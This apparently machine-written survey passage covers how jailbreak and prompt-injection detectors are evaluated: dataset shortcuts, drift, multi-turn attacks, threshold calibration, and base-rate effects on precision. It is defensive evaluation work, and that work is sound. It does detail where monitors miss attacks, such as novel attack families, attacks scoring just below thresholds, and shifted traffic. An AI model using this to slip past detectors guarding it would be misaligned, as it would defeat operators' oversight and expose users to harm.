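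The gap probably arises because a probe learns to recognise datasets as well as attacks. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a prompt's source was enough to classify it, and a separate classifier could identify that source from the same activations 89.1% of the time. However, the gap also appeared in datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts. Removing 14 internal features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

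Other researchers have withheld attack families instead of datasets. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports the largest drop for appeals to ethics, the family least similar in meaning to the others, and concludes that detectors are less likely to catch more distinctive strategies. The comparison is imperfect because withholding a common family also leaves the detector with less training data. By contrast, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught an average of 99.98% of attacks across four withheld families, with no false positives. However, those attacks all try to extract a system's hidden instructions, and families with a common goal may resemble each other far more than jailbreaks in general do.

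The clearest evidence about released detectors concerns prompt injections that reach AI agents through the output of their tools. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks, setting each threshold to give an FPR of 1%. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates agents doing office and banking tasks. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test came from the same generator as the training attacks and were placed in the same kinds of documents, but none of their texts appeared in the training inputs, so a search for exact copies would have missed the overlap.

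At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about three quarters of the AgentDojo attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless tool outputs in the same test. Lowering the FPR to 1% required a threshold so high that nearly all the attacks passed too, which is why recall fell to 2.1%. Shifted data can thus lower recall at a fixed FPR by raising the scores of harmless items, even if the detector still gives attacks high scores.

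Liu also tested whether training on an attack's wording helps PIGuard detect it in a different kind of text. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside tool outputs from a third benchmark, τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the samples with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with new attacks. Only nine attacks were new, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

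Horizon-Labs, another detector, did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% of injections in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the detector's training data, though the data did contain text similar in form to what agents read. Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of injections in BIPIA. A second AgentDojo test set replaced the original three attack templates with five different ones. This change made much less difference, raising recall to 87.9% for Horizon-Labs and 7.9% for PIGuard.

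These results suggest keeping whole datasets and attack families out of a jailbreak detector's training data, and writing some new samples that no developer could have used. New samples may be harder, so low recall on them doesn't prove that the training data overlapped with older test samples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* treats a 57.2% fall in performance on novel, private prompts as a possible sign that detectors had trained on public benchmarks. But those prompts included plausible professional contexts, which could also explain some of the fall.

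### Drift over time

A test set gradually stops representing current attacks. Piet and colleagues studied this with prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. At an FPR of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. An evaluator who tested it only at the start would have reported a recall of 99.8%.

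Their remedy was weekly self-training. People label only the first month of prompts. After that, the current detector labels all the new prompts each week, and the developers add these labels to the training data as if they were correct, then train a new detector on the result for the next week. The researchers compared this with a fixed detector and with one they retrained every week on human labels.

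| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training did as well as human labelling and cut the average miss rate at the stricter setting from 4.2% to 0.3%. The paper's margins of error, at most 0.06 percentage points for the self-trained detector, come from repeating the training ten times with different random seeds. They leave out the uncertainty caused by the small number of templates in the test data, so they make the result look more certain than it is.

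Self-training works only if the detector labels most new attacks correctly. An attack it misses enters the training data as a harmless prompt, and the next detector is trained to repeat the mistake. The first detector therefore has to be accurate. When it was trained on one week of human labels instead of a month, self-training gave a recall of 97.5% at an FPR of 1%, slightly lower than without retraining. At an FPR of 0.3%, self-training raised recall from 95.5% to 97.3%, but the gain almost disappeared when the researchers retrained monthly instead of weekly.

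The self-trained detector missed most wholly new attacks. Piet and colleagues generated prompts from two automated attack families, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from their data. Among the prompts that led a model to give a harmful answer, the detector caught 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG. A second monitor, which checks whether a suspicious wrapper also draws harmful answers to other requests, caught 51% and 79%, respectively. On the main dataset, this monitor did worse than the self-trained detector, partly because it is designed to detect only successful jailbreaks. Its recall on all attempts was 81.5% at a false positive rate of 1%.

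The drift in these data was also fairly mild. The researchers simulated much of it by drawing ten prompts a day from the 76 templates, based on votes by users of a jailbreak-sharing site. The same templates recur from week to week, so a retrained detector often encounters an attack it has already labelled. The study covers only single prompts, from a period when public jailbreaks were mostly written by hand. If attacks change faster, a detector may need human labels more often than these results suggest.

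### Attacks over several turns

Detectors that do well on single prompts can miss attacks that develop over a conversation. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors on 1,010 conversations, 210 of them attacks. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open detector from Alibaba, had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.36. It caught about 76 attacks, missed about 134 and raised around 14 false alarms. On the single prompts in JailbreakBench, its precision was almost the same, at 0.83, but its recall was 0.95.

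With 210 attacks, the 95% interval for that recall is about 0.30 to 0.43, so chance cannot explain the gap to 0.95. The number of turns may not explain the whole gap either, because the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of 0.50 on JailbreakBench and 0.60 on the conversations. It responds more to an attack's form than to the harmfulness of the request, and the conversations may contain more of the forms it detects.

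The developers' own system, also called DeepContext, leads the table with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83. It carries information from each turn to the next, which may help it, since most of the others judge a turn or a block of text by itself. But the test may also favour it. Two of the six attack sources and one of the four harmless sources also supplied some of its training data. The developers excluded the test samples from training, but Fomin's results show how much a shared source alone can help. Attack conversations were also longer than harmless ones, with a median of seven turns against four, so a system that had learned to associate length with attacks could benefit.

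Each of the six attack sources contributed 35 conversations. The paper doesn't report recall for individual sources, and with so few conversations from each, a recall near 50% would have a confidence interval of roughly 34% to 69%. The test is large enough to show that Qwen3Guard misses most of these attacks overall, but too small to rank detectors reliably on each type of attack.

The average time to detection should also be read alongside recall. Qwen3Guard flagged attacks after 3.12 turns on average, and DeepContext after 4.24. But Qwen3Guard's average excludes the many attacks it never flagged, and Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that it caught mainly the obvious ones, which a detector can recognise early.

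Recall on any fixed set of attacks overstates how well a detector protects against people who adapt to it, so Liu treats the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* as upper bounds.

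## Setting the threshold under a limit on false positives

Recall figures for two detectors are comparable only if both flag about the same share of harmless prompts. PIGuard's drop in recall on AgentDojo under a 1% limit on false positives shows how much recall can depend on the threshold. An operator with a limit on false positives can set the threshold to meet it.

### From a limit to a threshold

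The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the highest acceptable FPR, α.
2. Run the detector on a set C of harmless prompts, called the calibration set, and find the score that only a share α of them exceed.
3. Freeze the threshold at that score.
4. Measure FPR on harmless prompts that played no part in step 2, and recall on a separate set of attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues write step 2 as

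τ = Q_{1−α}({s(x; R) : x ∈ C})

where Q_{1−α} is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. With α = 1% and 10,000 harmless prompts, the evaluator sorts the scores from highest to lowest and takes the 101st as τ. Exactly 100 prompts then score above τ, or fewer if several share that score. The invented detector's middle threshold fits this description, because it flags 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts.

If those 10,000 prompts were the calibration set, however, the threshold would have been chosen to give an FPR of 1% on them, so that figure would not show how the detector treats new prompts. Even when new prompts come from the same source, the true FPR depends on which prompts were drawn for calibration. For a 1% limit and 10,000 calibration prompts, it will be between about 0.8% and 1.2% in 95% of draws. With 1,000 prompts the range is 0.55% to 1.8%, and with 200 it is 0.3% to 3.6%.

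Researchers often omit the FPR from step 4. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys defences against poisoned documents in retrieval systems and counts 12 with no reported FPR at the threshold they would use in deployment.

Checks that run in the same system have to share one limit on false positives. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that flags a query if any of three signals exceeds its own threshold. Each threshold was set for an FPR of 5%, so the combined FPR could have been as high as 15%, and it was about 14%. Dividing the limit by three keeps the combined FPR within it, but requires more calibration data. The thresholds were set using 450 harmless queries, so a combined limit of 1% would allow each signal to flag only one of them.

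The evaluator also has to decide which actions count as a flag, since some systems can refer a doubtful item to a human reviewer. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence for a standard that connects models to tools. The same run had an FPR of 11.70% and a recall of 94.77% under one way of counting decisions, but an FPR of 1.51% and a recall of 0.80% under another. Neither pair of figures shows that the system sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer.

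### How many harmless prompts a check requires

To rule out an FPR of 1% or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs at least 299 independent harmless prompts, and the detector must flag none of them. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. The same calculation gives the upper limit on the miss rate when a detector misses nothing.

A test of the minimum size, 299 prompts with no false positives allowed, would reject many good detectors. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the evaluator can accept up to 12 false positives and still rule out an FPR of 1%, and the same detector would pass about 79% of the time. Measuring the FPR precisely takes even more prompts.

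| Purpose of the test | Prompts for a 1% limit | Prompts for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the limit with no false positives | 299 | 2,995 |
| Confirm the limit about four times in five when the true FPR is half of it | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
| Measure an FPR at the limit to within a fifth of its value | about 9,500 | about 96,000 |

At its strict threshold, the invented detector flagged 10 of 10,000 harmless prompts. The 95% interval for its FPR is about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the test doesn't establish that the rate is at most 0.1%. In one configuration, the detector in *SALLIE* flagged none of 460 harmless test images, but the upper end of the 95% interval for its FPR is still 0.80%, eight times the limit its developers had set on the validation data. If many prompts come from the same source or user, the evaluator needs more of them, because they carry less information than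 independent prompts, as do attacks built from one template.

### High AUROC with almost no recall

Suppose every attack scores just below the top 2% of harmless prompts. Each attack outranks 98% of harmless prompts, so AUROC is 0.98. But with an FPR limit of 1%, the threshold lies above every attack, so recall is zero. If the operator raised the limit to slightly more than 2%, recall would rise to 100%.

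A detector can have zero recall at an FPR of α and still have an AUROC as high as 1 − α, which is 0.99 for a limit of 1%. A high AUROC therefore guarantees very little about recall at a strict limit, although most detectors do better than this worst case. Recall at the limit depends on how the attacks rank against the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, such as questions about security research or violent fiction.

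### Scores with too few values

A detector that uses only a few distinct scores can have the same problem for a different reason. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a guardrail that uses a language model to judge a conversation and return a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer sets the threshold, which is 0.7 in the example configuration. OpenAI tested four models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The results table, unchanged between January and March 2026, covers only models released in 2025.

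| Model used as detector | AUROC | Precision at 90% recall | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.000 |

The default model has an AUROC of 0.928 but zero recall at an FPR of 1%. Coarse scores would explain this. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.95 to 1,800 of 2,000 attacks and 60 of 2,000 harmless conversations, and a score of 0 to everything else. Any threshold between the two scores gives a recall of 90% and an FPR of 3%. A limit of 1% allows only 20 false positives, but the 60 harmless conversations have the same score, so any threshold flags all of them or none. To meet the limit, the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.95 or above, where the detector flags nothing.

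This example has a precision of 96.8% and an AUROC of 0.935, close to the published figures for gpt-4.1-mini. At a recall of 95%, the model's precision drops to 50.0%, the same as flagging every conversation in a balanced sample. The model therefore seems to have only one useful operating point, at an FPR of about 3%, with no other operating point between that and flagging everything.

OpenAI advises developers to raise the threshold to between 0.8 and 0.9 if they get too many false positives, and notes that smaller models give noisier confidence estimates. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would change nothing, and raising it slightly further would stop the detector from flagging anything. Before adjusting a threshold, a developer should count how many distinct scores the detector produces and how many harmless conversations receive the highest one.

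SecML, a library for testing the security of machine learning, can hide this gap because it calculates recall at a given FPR by drawing straight lines between the points of the ROC curve. For the example, it would report a recall of 30% at an FPR of 1%. An operator could achieve that only by flagging a random third of the conversations with the top score.

Simple rule-based detectors can fail in the same way. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested detectors of web attacks, with thresholds set on 73,491 harmless requests. At an FPR limit of 0.1%, one version of a rule set caught only 11% of Log4Shell attacks. Most of these attacks scored exactly 5, the weight of one critical rule, and the threshold was just above 5.

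The near-perfect results for gpt-4.1 and gpt-5 show that a language model can work well as a detector at a 1% limit, at least on this benchmark. But gpt-4.1 wrote the harmless conversations by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues, and 14,000 of the 18,673 attacks in the full pool come from one collection. Differences between the sources may make the two classes easier to separate, as Fomin found with other datasets. Developers can use OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* to rerun the benchmark on their own labelled conversations and draw the ROC curve.

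### Curated prompts and real users

A threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt may produce more false positives than the limit allows on another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with four detectors that read a model's internal signals and with windowed perplexity, a baseline that measures how statistically unusual the text is. They ran all five on four open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve attack families.

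The detector they studied most closely, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it takes the k benign references nearest to the prompt and counts how many malicious ones are nearer still. If m_j malicious references are nearer than the j-th benign one, the layer's value is

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m_1 + … + m_k)/k

The value at each layer is the average position of the k benign references in a list of all references sorted by distance. A second algorithm then scores how unusual the sequence of values is across layers. The other internal detectors are GradSafe, which compares gradients; HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations; and a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts.

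The researchers first set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed near 5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the measured FPR to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations exceeded 5%.

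The gap arose because Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the probe, part of the reason may be that 300 of the benign references also came from Dolly. Small samples don't explain the gap, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. However, the harmless labels in WildChat are automatic, so some of the apparent false positives could be attacks.

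The wrong threshold also made recall look much better. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families with the Dolly threshold, but its FPR on ToxicChat was 23.6%. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, the FPR fell to 5.4% and mean recall to 57.0%. On Llama-3, the same change lowered mean recall from 93.3% to 74.2%.

### Recall at limits of 5% and 1%

The table below gives recall for two of the detectors with thresholds set on real users' prompts. AUROC and recall are averages over the twelve families.

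| Model | MTK: AUROC | MTK: recall at 5% | MTK: recall at 1% | Probe: AUROC | Probe: recall at 5% | Probe: recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

No internal detector had a mean recall above 41.6% at the 1% limit. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC, 0.962, but its recall was 17.4%. The probe had a lower AUROC on the same model but caught more than twice as many attacks. On Llama-2, the perplexity baseline had a mean AUROC of only 0.574, but its mean recall at the 1% limit was 17.1%, compared with 12.5% for MTK. About half of the baseline's mean recall came from a single attack family, SAA, in which it caught every sample.

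MTK almost entirely missed the SAA family on Llama-3. On Llama-2, its AUROC for SAA was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the samples at an FPR of 5.4%, compared with all of them at 7.6%. With 500 harmless prompts in the evaluation set, the higher FPR means 38 false positives instead of 27. Recall changed so much because the SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold for the lower FPR. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, recall at that FPR would have been about 73%.

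A slightly lower threshold would have solved that problem, but it would not have helped HiddenDetect on Llama-3, whose AUROC for SAA was 0.090. Most harmless prompts scored higher than the attacks, so any threshold low enough to catch many attacks would also flag most harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues call the first case an operating-point failure and the second a ranking failure. At the 5% limit, 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model had a recall below 20% on at least one attack family of 50 or more samples despite an AUROC of at least 0.85. Nine pairs still did when SAA was excluded.

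The 1% results are less precise than they appear in the table. On 500 harmless prompts, a 1% limit allows only five false positives, and the internal detectors' actual false positive rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The table also isn't a general ranking of detectors. The researchers had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all four, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so detectors built on newer ones could do better or worse. The attacks are published prompts whose writers weren't trying to evade these detectors, so recall would probably be lower against attackers who were.

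### What changes when the reference data change

MTK's score for a prompt depends on its reference prompts, so the developer can improve recall on a family of jailbreaks by changing the references and keeping the same threshold rule. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA, none of which appeared in the test, and then set the threshold again for an FPR of 5%. They averaged the results over three sets of references.

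| Model | SAA recall before | SAA recall after | Mean recall on the other 11 families before | Mean recall on the other 11 families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Replacing the same 200 references with ordinary harmful prompts did not raise SAA recall on any model, so the gains in SAA recall came from the references' resemblance to SAA. On three models the change modestly lowered recall on the other families, and on Mistral it lowered recall on every family, including SAA. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore needs to set the threshold again and remeasure recall on every family.

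Random changes to the reference data can matter as much. With the test prompts held fixed, MTK's recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100% on Mistral depending on which references were drawn, while its overall AUROC stayed fairly stable. MTK's released settings include a fixed random seed for each model. Those seeds ranked second of 50 runs by mean AUROC on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why they ranked so high, but results from a single seed may be better than a developer should expect from a different draw.

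### Published rules for choosing a threshold

*SALLIE* and the 2025 paper on Anthropic's classifiers both choose thresholds by minimising misses under a limit on false positives, but they define the limit differently.

SALLIE's developers used one limit for text and one for images. The detector finds the reference examples closest to an input at several layers of a model, and its score is the share of those examples that are malicious, averaged across the layers. In the most thorough version of the procedure, the developers tried 175 combinations of settings for each model and type of input. For each combination, they found the threshold with the lowest miss rate at an FPR of 0.1% or less on validation data, and they kept the best combination.

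| Model and input | Miss rate, validation | Miss rate, test | FPR, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 4% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-3, images | 23% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 3% | 34.3% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5, images | 15% | 0% | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2, text | 26% | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLM2, images | 29% | 71.8% | 0% |

On the test data, the FPR was as high as 6.0% for text and 10.7% for images. Chance cannot explain this, because a true FPR of 0.1% would produce about one false positive in 600 harmless texts, and Gemma-3 produced 36. The validation and test prompts came from different sources. Over 98% of the harmless validation texts were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, while the test used questions, instructions and hotel reviews. Gemma-3 flagged 11% of the harmless Dolly prompts but none of the hotel reviews.

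More tuning also made one result worse. For images on Phi-3.5, the full search produced a threshold of 0.06, so the detector could flag an image when only about 6% of its nearest references were malicious. This threshold met the limit of one false positive on the 1,000 harmless validation images, but it gave 49 false positives among 460 test images. When the developers kept the other settings shared across models and adjusted only the threshold, they got 0.682, which gave 97.5% recall and no false positives. They still needed to adjust the threshold, because the shared value of 0.90 gave an F1 of 0.50, which implies a recall of about a third.

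A single limit on false positives across all texts can also allow a much higher error rate on a small group of prompts. The harmless validation texts included 250 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that models tend to refuse. Since the limit allowed 14 false positives among 14,292 texts, a detector could have flagged 14 of these 250 prompts (5.6%) and still passed.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, avoided this by setting three limits. In their system, the predecessor of the one by Cunningham and colleagues, the prompt and response classifiers each have their own threshold. The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds and chose the pair with the highest recall on a set of jailbreak attempts, provided that the whole system met all three conditions:

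- On multi-turn WildChat conversations, FPR rises by no more than 0.5 percentage points compared with the model alone.
- On single-turn WildChat prompts, FPR is at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, FPR rises by no more than 5 percentage points.

Under this rule, good performance on ordinary conversations cannot make up for too many flags on difficult ones. Testing the whole system also avoids counting prompts twice when both classifiers flag them. Measuring the increase over the model alone suits an operator who wants to know what the classifiers add, because a user loses nothing when a classifier blocks a request the model would have refused anyway. But because the first and third limits apply only to this increase, they do not cap the total number of harmless requests the system refuses.

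With thresholds chosen this way, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations with Claude. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, had refused about 44% of traffic. The new system also refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training augmentations, compared with 14% for the model alone. Sharma and colleagues describe choosing the thresholds on the dataset that contains these attempts, so the 95% may be slightly high. The system covered only chemical weapons, and refusals increased more on questions about chemistry, so the 0.38 points would not apply to a service used mainly by chemists.

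*SALLIE* has the nominally stricter limit, but the three-limit rule is the better example for an operator to follow. This is partly because it uses real users' conversations for two of its limits, and its operating point held up on real traffic. How high each limit should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Another option is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that use business software, does this and freezes the threshold before testing, so its results describe a setting that an operator could use. But this rule places no limit on FPR, and the threshold it selects depends on the mix of jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the validation set. For the invented detector, it would choose the middle threshold, with an F1 of 0.90. If the test set held 100,000 harmless prompts instead of 10,000,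 F1 would be 0.706 at the strict threshold and 0.621 at the middle one, so the rule would choose the strict threshold.

A frozen threshold can also become unsuitable when users' prompts change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests alarms for such changes in 800 runs across four classifiers. An alarm followed the change in 91.5% of runs, but in 5.6% of runs the alarm also went off in a comparison stream where nothing had changed. To reset the threshold after an alarm, an operator needs a fresh sample of harmless prompts, and someone has to check it for attacks. Any attacks left in the sample would tend to have high scores, which would raise the threshold and lower recall.

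## Precision and unseen misses in real traffic

The invented detector's test set has one attack for every ten harmless prompts. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of real traffic, and precision falls as that share shrinks, even if recall and FPR stay the same.

### From recall and FPR to precision

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the FPR. Of all the prompts that arrive, a share π × r are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π) × f are harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

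precision = (π × r) / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a flag given an attack (recall) into the probability of an attack given a flag (precision). Suppose a service receives a million prompts and 1,000 of them are attacks, a base rate of 0.1%.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision in the test set | Precision in traffic |
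|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 400 | 999 | 98.4% | 37.5% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 90% | 8.3% |
| Loose | 980 | 20 | 99,900 | 49.5% | 1.0% |

The same rule can be written as the number of true alarms per false alarm:

TP / FP = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The factor r / f depends on the detector and its threshold. It is 600 at the strict threshold, 90 at the middle one and 9.8 at the loose one. The other factor depends on the traffic. It is 1/10 in the test set and 1/999 in the million prompts, so at the same threshold, the detector raises about a hundredth as many true alarms per false alarm in traffic as in the test set.

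At such a low base rate, FPR affects precision much more than recall does. If the detector at its middle threshold caught all 1,000 attacks rather than 900, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving the FPR instead would raise it to 15.3%. At 90% recall, the FPR would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct.

### Axelsson's argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive have it.

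He then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 0.002%. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, that figure would fall to 58%. If the detector caught every intrusion but flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses false alarms, and that false alarms should be judged against the number of intrusions one expects to find.

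The calculation follows from Bayes' rule, but two of its inputs were guesses. Axelsson called his intrusion frequencies subjective. He also assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most about 50% false alarms. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Several of the published detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario allowed.

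Later security work had the same problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They later traced this to the base rate, and they advise against letting such a detector raise alerts without further filtering. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

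### What carries over from a benchmark

Precision on a benchmark depends on the share of attacks its developers included. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacking in an AI agent's tool-call records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the test sets that also contained normal samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

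One of the detectors they tested had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%. Half of the test samples were attacks, so its precision on them was about 80%. If 2% of samples were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, with 12.2 false alarms for every attack it caught. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

These projections assume recall and FPR stay the same in the new traffic. But FPR depends on the mix of harmless prompts, just as pooled recall depends on the mix of attack families. Suppose 3% of the harmless prompts in real traffic are difficult, such as security questions and violent fiction. If the invented detector flags 30% of these and 1% of the rest, its FPR is 1.87% and its precision is 4.6% instead of 8.3%.

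In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. At its false positive rate (FPR) of about 1.3% on ordinary test prompts, its precision would be 89.3% with one attack in ten prompts, 43.1% with one in a hundred and 7.0% with one in a thousand. On harmless prompts about security, selected from public collections, its FPR was 31.4%. This rate varied by source: it was 37.0% on prompts from the LMSYS chatbot logs and 4.7% on prompts from Dolly.

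Shire and Kim then added 419 difficult harmless prompts to the training data. The FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on a similar, specially written test set, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. An evaluator who used only the specially written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Detectors also often misclassify harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the commercial detector Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of them, and every dedicated jailbreak detector had a mean false positive rate above 25%. A service whose users often try role-play prompts could therefore see far more false alarms than one that answers tax questions.

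A detector's FPR can also vary widely between benchmarks. AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and measured a recall of 88.3% on AgentDojo and 87.4% on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. But the FPR was 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift, where 27% of the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be 32.0% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

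Recall is also unstable when the attacks change. For the detector with the AUROC of 0.879, a single change to the attacks lowered recall from 77.1% to 3.3%, although Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the altered attacks would still work. When they trained the same type of detector on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo, it flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones. When recall and FPR are nearly equal, precision is close to the base rate, so a flagged session is about as likely to be hijacked as any other.

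### How common jailbreak attempts are

The base rate of 0.1% in the running example is an assumption. Providers could measure the rate in their own traffic, but Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions prevent researchers from testing on that traffic. Attacks make up 16.6% of Piet and colleagues' dataset, but that share reflects how they assembled it. Other researchers have used public logs and surveys, and their figures measure different things.

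One method is to search logs for known jailbreak prompts. *WildChat* (2024) found one such prompt 408 times in its collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. If each use came from a separate conversation, that prompt appeared in about 0.04% of them. The total share of jailbreak attempts must be higher, because there were other known prompts and a search for known wording misses new attacks. However, the rate may not apply to commercial services. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) argues that jailbreak attempts are typically more common on public platforms, where users are anonymous.

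Another method uses toxicity as a substitute for intent. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) classifies a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's text has a toxicity score above 0.5, and as a successful one if the model's text also scores above 0.5. This counts abusive users who aren't attempting a jailbreak and misses attackers who are polite. The researchers also read a sample of conversations from hacking events and from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats. Most were not jailbreak attempts, although the researchers had expected these users to be more likely to try.

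Reading a filtered sample of prompts gives a jailbreak rate only for that sample. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among 1,200 WildChat prompts, or 4.5%, but all 1,200 had led a model to produce toxic text. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes 50 real jailbreak attempts, the top five for each of ten models. These examples confirm that people attempt jailbreaks but can't be used to estimate how often.

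Surveys of jailbreaking count users rather than prompts. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), about a quarter of roughly 900 chatbot users said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, often out of curiosity or for entertainment. If each of those users tried once and everyone in the sample sent 1,000 prompts, jailbreak attempts would make up 0.025% of prompts. With ten attempts each, the figure would be 0.25%.

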